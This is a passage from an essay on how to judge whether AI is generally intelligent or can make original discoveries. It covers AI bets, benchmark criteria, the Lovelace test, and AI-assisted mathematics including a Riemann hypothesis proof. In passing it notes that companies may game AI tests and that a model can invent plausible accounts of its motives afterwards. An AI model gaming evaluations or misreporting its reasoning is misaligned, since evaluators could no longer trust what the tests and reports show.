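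- A model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.
- A laboratory trains one model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.
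- A model wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away, without breaking any, at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030 they wanted odds of three to one in their favour, so a taker would need to be more than 75% sure of winning. Some readers complained that a person who put the danger at 30% had no reason to accept. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took the danger seriously should put their probability much higher than 30%.

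The unusually detailed resolution criteria named the cloud companies whose prices would determine the cost of a training run, and a blog post that would set the normal time for unloading a dishwasher. Two people accepted the bet. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded long before either deadline, Barnett on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu on 23 December of that year.

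Barnett conceded before he thought he had lost. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% on all 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought defeat was very likely and a win would probably rest on a technicality. He had already written on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he and Tamay would probably lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on those benchmarks. He blamed his overly long AI timelines and his failure to extrapolate the trends on the benchmarks he had chosen. He came to think that even 80% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, wouldn't show high competence in a subject.

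Besiroglu has since bet in the other direction. In 2025 he bet Litt that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, for at most $100,000 each. The cost limit is precise, but mathematicians will have to judge whether the papers meet the standard.

### Precise criteria and broad ones

A developer can meet a precise criterion without producing the ability it was meant to represent. For example, a company could meet Barnett and Besiroglu's spending milestone simply by wasting $1 billion. Olympiad gold is a better criterion, but in July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this revealed little about progress, because those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve and the sixth was far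 harder. With different problems, the same models might have missed gold, or researchers might have learned much more from the results.

Planned Obsolescence suggests that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are probably disproportionately easy for AI. A likely reason is that a company can train a model on millions of attempts if a program can score the answers. A commenter on the Marcus-Brundage wager made the related point that companies have a commercial motive to game tests of AI, while nobody has a similar motive to game tests of human intelligence.

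Precise criteria can also miss an ability that a system has. One reader remarked of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer that an AI might become dictator of every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. Metaculus's question could stay open for years after a system deserved to be called general, because of an old video game or a missing list of SAT papers.

Judges with discretion can correct mistakes like these. One commenter on the wager had spent the holidays arguing about how much of a Nazi sympathiser the Baroness in *The Sound of Music* is meant to seem. Someone writing an answer key would have to pick a side. Marcus replied that if he were a judge, he would accept "hard to say, here are some considerations in each direction" as a great answer. But judges with discretion can also disagree. The same commenter said that many viewers are unsure whether the killer in *No Country for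 Old Men* murders the hero's wife. Another reader replied that we know he does, and that an AI that missed it would certainly not be AGI. These two people might therefore mark the same answer differently, even though this is one of the easy tasks.

Appointing a single judge avoids a split panel. Taylor's list includes a $1,000 bet between Michael Druggan and another social media user. They agreed that Litt alone will decide at the end of 2030 whether AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. The bet will almost certainly have a clear winner, but the result will be evidence of Litt's opinion, so anyone who distrusts his taste can dismiss it.

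A better compromise is to fix the procedure in advance and keep the content secret. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes that a judge design tasks the machine hasn't seen, because developers end up tuning their models to any fixed set of questions. For the film task, the judges could choose 20 films released in the month before the deadline and write all the questions before testing any machine. Twenty adults who had watched each film once could answer the same questions, and the machine would pass if it did at least as well as the median adult. Disputed questions would then lower the adults' scores as well as the machine's.

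Books and screenplays need a different procedure. One commenter suggested mixing AI texts with prize-winning human ones that the judges haven't read. The machine would pass if the judges grouped its work with the winners. The terms would also have to limit how many drafts the machine may submit, since $1 million would pay for many and a person who picks the best one is doing part of the work. Marcus and Brundage could try this procedure now with only human books. If their intended judges can't reliably tell Pulitzer finalists from other novels in a blind reading, those judges won't be able to say whether a machine's novel is of Pulitzer calibre.

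## Original discovery

Marcus and Brundage's list of tasks includes a Nobel-calibre discovery made with little human help. Doubt that machines can make original discoveries is much older than language models. In 1843, Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not "originate anything" but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow an analysis but had no power to anticipate new truths.

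Turing replied in his 1950 paper that Lovelace had been describing one machine, and that the evidence available to her didn't show that every machine must lack originality. He then considered two readings of her objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new, and he asked in response who could be sure that their own original work had not simply grown from what they had been taught. The other was that a machine can never surprise us, and he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought people overlooked this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. That assumption is false, since a programmer can write a short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether it will ever stop.

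Surprise is a low standard for originality. A pocket calculator can surprise anyone who uses it to find the square root of a long number. Turing expected the objection that the creative act happens in the person who feels surprised, and replied that the same would apply to surprise at a person or a book. He was right that surprise can't distinguish people from machines, but that also means it can't show that a machine is original.

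### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a harder standard in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They complained that the Turing test encourages programmers to build tricks to fool the judges. A machine passes their test if it produces something its designers cannot explain, given everything they know about its design and stored knowledge. The output must come from a process the machine can repeat, so a hardware fault doesn't count.

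This was a demanding test for the programs of the time. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a story-writing program called BRUTUS, which failed because they could trace its stories to rules they had written.

Today's neural networks may pass the Lovelace Test too easily. One model invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai. It had no hardware fault, and it makes such errors repeatedly. Nobody can trace in detail how its billions of weights led to those particular dates, so the wrong birthdays pass the test on a strict reading of "explain".

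If "explain" is read loosely, no machine passes, because the designers can say that training adjusted the weights and that the computer then multiplied and added. They could print out every multiplication. But that explanation applies equally well to any output, whether it is a wrong birthday or a brilliant proof.

A reading between these would require a specific explanation that a person can follow, but then the result would depend on how much the designers happen to know. A machine that had passed would fail once researchers worked out how it produced its output. A mathematician's discovery wouldn't become less original if neuroscientists learned how her brain had made it, so the designers' knowledge seems to be the wrong thing to measure. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), which discusses whether any machine has passed, makes the fair point that surprising results are not the same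 as creativity, and the same is true of unexplained results.

A better test would look at what the machine contributed. Claims that machines can't make original discoveries run together at least three abilities:

- **Solving a posed problem.** Somebody states a problem, and the machine finds a solution that nobody had.
- **Choosing a worthwhile problem.** The machine decides what to work on, and specialists agree that it was worth doing.
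- **Creating a new theory.** The machine introduces concepts or principles that explain what the existing ones don't.

People don't always show all three together. Bernhard Riemann posed his famous hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859 and never proved it.

### Problems that people posed

FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose authors already know the answers. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch later corrected many errors and issued a new set of 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set in September 2026, missing one problem. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The differences between the two sets are far too small to explain the rise.

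These results refute any claim that language models can't do research-level mathematics on request. They aren't discoveries, because somebody already knew each answer. Epoch has also tested models on 68 open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, so nobody could have leaked the solutions. Astra reportedly solved 2 (about 3%) within the fixed budget and 5 (about 7%) across all attempts. Low rates are unsurprising because people had already tried these problems and had probably solved the easiest of Erdős's questions. Even two solutions would refute the claim that such a system can only repeat answers it has seen.

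Earlier in the year, in April, an amateur used ChatGPT to solve another open problem, this one 60 years old. The mathematician Terence Tao called it "a nice achievement" in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* (2026), but thought it too early to judge its long-term significance. In May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute search. He added that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

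OpenAI made a larger claim in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, wrote that month of "the sheer magnitude of what frontier models can now do". This is a specialist's praise rather than a check of the proof, and nobody seems to have publicly certified OpenAI's result. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so outsiders should treat those as unverified until somebody checks them.

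### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive result came in November. For numbers s greater than 1, Riemann's zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. It equals zero at every negative even number. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

This matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

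In May 2026 hardly anyone was working on the problem. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it.

Six months later Sutherland was checking such a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with Claude. A proof in Lean can still mislead people in two ways. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that experts need to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. The checking software might also have a fault that lets a false step through.

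The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, checked both the statement of Alpöge's theorem and its proof within a day. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the proof covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, though not every version that mathematicians have proposed.

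By early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the proof. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nobody had yet published a complete human-readable account. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was delighted to see the hypothesis proved, but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had done so much of the work. He also noted that no human fully understood the proof yet.

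The independent checks show that the theorem is true, but the evidence for who did what is Alpöge's own account. He works for the company that makes Claude, and the company first sold shares to the public that same week. He writes that he steered the project towards a promising approach over several months and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with setting the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics. The admission makes his account more believable, because he is unlikely to have supplied parts that he doesn't understand. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing the proof in that state.

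This evidence refutes the claim that no system built on a language model could help to solve a problem this important, but it leaves open whether such a system could do so without an expert to guide it.

### Who does the selecting

Some sceptics would still credit the people unless the machine itself selected which of its outputs were worth keeping. If a program typed random letters, and an enormous team of mathematicians read everything and published the rare page with a valid proof on it, the discoveries would be real, but the mathematicians would deserve all the credit.

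When people pick one draft out of N, their choice supplies at most log₂ N bits of information. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts therefore supplies at most about 10 bits, roughly enough to specify two letters of the alphabet. A proof that fills several pages contains far more, so when people keep one draft in a thousand, most of the information in it must have come from the model. The random typist, by contrast, would need so many drafts that the choice among them would supply the entire proof.

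A few bits can still be decisive. Ten yes-or-no decisions about which approach to pursue supply only ten bits, but a project might make no progress without them. Alpöge's guidance may have been decisive in this way. Researchers could test this by giving the same system the same problem without a specialist and seeing whether it reaches the same approach.

In mathematics, a program can do a lot of the selecting by running Lean on every attempt and discarding whatever fails. This meets the sceptic's demand as far as correctness is concerned. But Lean will also accept a proof that 3 × 8 = 24, and endless other truths that nobody needs, so someone or something still has to pick out the interesting ones. Readers can therefore infer little about the originality of OpenAI's model from the number 722 unless they also know how many manuscripts it wrote and who decided which to publish.

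The results are weaker where no program can check the work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished projects intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

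This is useful evidence because the questions were open-ended and the judges knew the subject well. But the sample is very small, and agents whose papers were good enough half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The judges had also already answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. At most, the study shows that these agents didn't reliably turn a good question into good research.

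A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to assign credit after a discovery. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery may be genuine, but part of it was the group's. This resembles contamination, except that the answer may have reached the model through a conversation instead of its training data. Only a full record of what people told Claude, and when, could settle this.

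### Choosing the problem

In August, Anthropic had reported a smaller result that bears on the second ability. Its staff had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that a larger share of the zeta function's zeros have real part 1/2 than anyone had established before. Anthropic describes this as an unintended by-product of the request. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two of the company's mathematicians did so, while a third member of staff worked with Claude on a Lean version of the proof, which passed a check by a standard validation tool.

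According to TechSpot, the human input was mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to "keep going". Maynard thought the result seemed to supply a new idea that the problem had needed. Sutherland told Scientific American the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

Sutherland's description seems fair, but Claude's choice was rather narrow. Its staff had picked the subject, and mathematicians have been raising the proven share of such zeros for decades, so this was already known to be a worthwhile target. Claude showed that it could give up on a goal that was impossible at the time and find a valuable one nearby. It would be a much bigger step to start with the whole of mathematics and decide that some neglected question deserves a year's work.

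At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and David Deutsch discussed a test that includes this step. Deutsch, who proposed the principle that a computer can simulate any finite physical system, doesn't think that current language models are generally intelligent. Altman asked whether it would convince him if a future GPT-8 worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it had done so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one. Deutsch said he thought it would, and Altman accepted this as the test.

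Deutsch deserves credit for naming something that would change his mind, as Carlini asks sceptics to do. But nobody in the exchange set a deadline or appointed a judge. Physicists might also need decades to find out whether a theory of quantum gravity is correct, because the effects that would distinguish it from its rivals are extremely small.

A system's account of why it chose a problem is the weakest part of the evidence, since a model, like a person, can easily write a convincing account of its motives afterwards. A dated log of everything the system tried and abandoned would be harder to fake. If a user had asked the system to solve quantum gravity, that request would be the real reason it chose the problem.

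An easier test could be run without waiting for a theory of quantum gravity. A system could propose 20 research problems in some field, and 20 specialists could propose one each. A panel that didn't know who had proposed which problem would rank all 40, then rank them again five years later, when researchers had worked on some of them. If the system's problems ranked as high as the specialists', it would be hard to maintain that machines can only work on what people give them.

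### General relativity from old books

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing the third ability by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

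A machine passing the test would be excellent evidence, but a failure would be much weaker evidence, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed it too.

It also has an unusually clear pass mark. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) General relativity implies an extra turn per orbit of

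> 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. A machine would have to derive this figure from principles of its own, without adjusting a constant to make it fit.

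The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. So the machine would have several of the main ingredients, along with a strong hint that gravity was the problem to work on.

Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, doubts that a language model could pass. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too little data for induction, and he couldn't have deduced his axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that the discovery needed abduction, which he says language models are "structurally incapable" of. He thinks a system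 with a physically consistent model of the world might manage it.

Zahavy may be right that general relativity needed abduction. But to show that language models can't perform abduction, he also has to assume that a system trained by induction can only perform induction. That assumption would also imply that language models can't perform deduction, which Zahavy says AI is rapidly mastering.

Nobody can run Hassabis's test by telling a current model to forget everything after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a model can depend on recognising a famous episode. The researchers gave a model pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the existing account. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names. When they replaced every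 name, it was right only 48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even then, it picked out relativity every time, because it could recognise the formula.

Researchers have therefore trained new models on old texts. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis used only material from before 1900. He gave the model descriptions of experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but 张 reports that it failed most of the time and mainly imitated the style of its sources. The sceptic's complaint about selection applies here too, because only someone who knows what Einstein found can spot the promising sentence.

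A larger model called talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe some of the difficulties:

- Later facts got in, probably through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. The model knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War.
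- The text comes from scanned pages. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on the raw scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.
- The model's inventiveness is still slight. After seeing some examples of Python, a language invented about 60 years after its cutoff, it could write a few very short programs. In one case it worked out how to decode a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus.

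*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a way to measure the first problem. The researchers ask a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Any correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff suggests a leak. Anyone who claims to have passed Hassabis's test should publish a similar check, with many questions about physics.

The failures so far are weak evidence of a limit, because these models are much smaller than the leading ones and have had much less training. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There may not be enough old text to train anything like GPT-6 Astra. But Einstein had read far less than a trillion words, so on Chollet's definition of intelligence, the shortage of text does little to excuse the models' failures.

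### Theories of invented worlds

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another approach, which is to give AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. This avoids both contamination and the shortage of old books, because researchers can generate new worlds as needed.

In one such experiment, Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data on many imaginary solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law for each system instead of finding the one law behind them. The model was built for orbits, so the result doesn't show what a leading language model would do.

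*Unsatz* (2026) tested nine language models as scientific agents. Each agent had to experiment on simulated systems and build models that explained them, which meant working out each model's structure as well as estimating its parameters. The best agent succeeded on 48 of 80 systems. Even when agents had identified a system's hidden states or worked out which parts affected which, they sometimes wrote inadequate equations. They also accepted changes that improved the fit to data they had already used, instead of testing the new version under conditions where it might fail.

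Succeeding in 60% of the worlds is real progress towards the third ability, because the agents had to find the form of each explanation themselves. But building a model of a small simulated system falls far short of replacing the concepts of space and time. No AI system seems to have produced a new theory of nature that scientists have accepted. The Riemann proof might contain new mathematical theory, but early reviewers say that one of its core ideas is to carry over methods from the Weil conjectures, a related set of problems solved in the twentieth century. They can't tell how much of the proof is new until they understand all of it.

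*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that it would be an important result in itself if machines learned to find the laws of artificial worlds and to rediscover relativity from old books, but still produced nothing comparable in present-day physics. The machines might lack some ability that the tests missed, or physics might have no simple, testable revolution left to find, in which case people wouldn't find one either.
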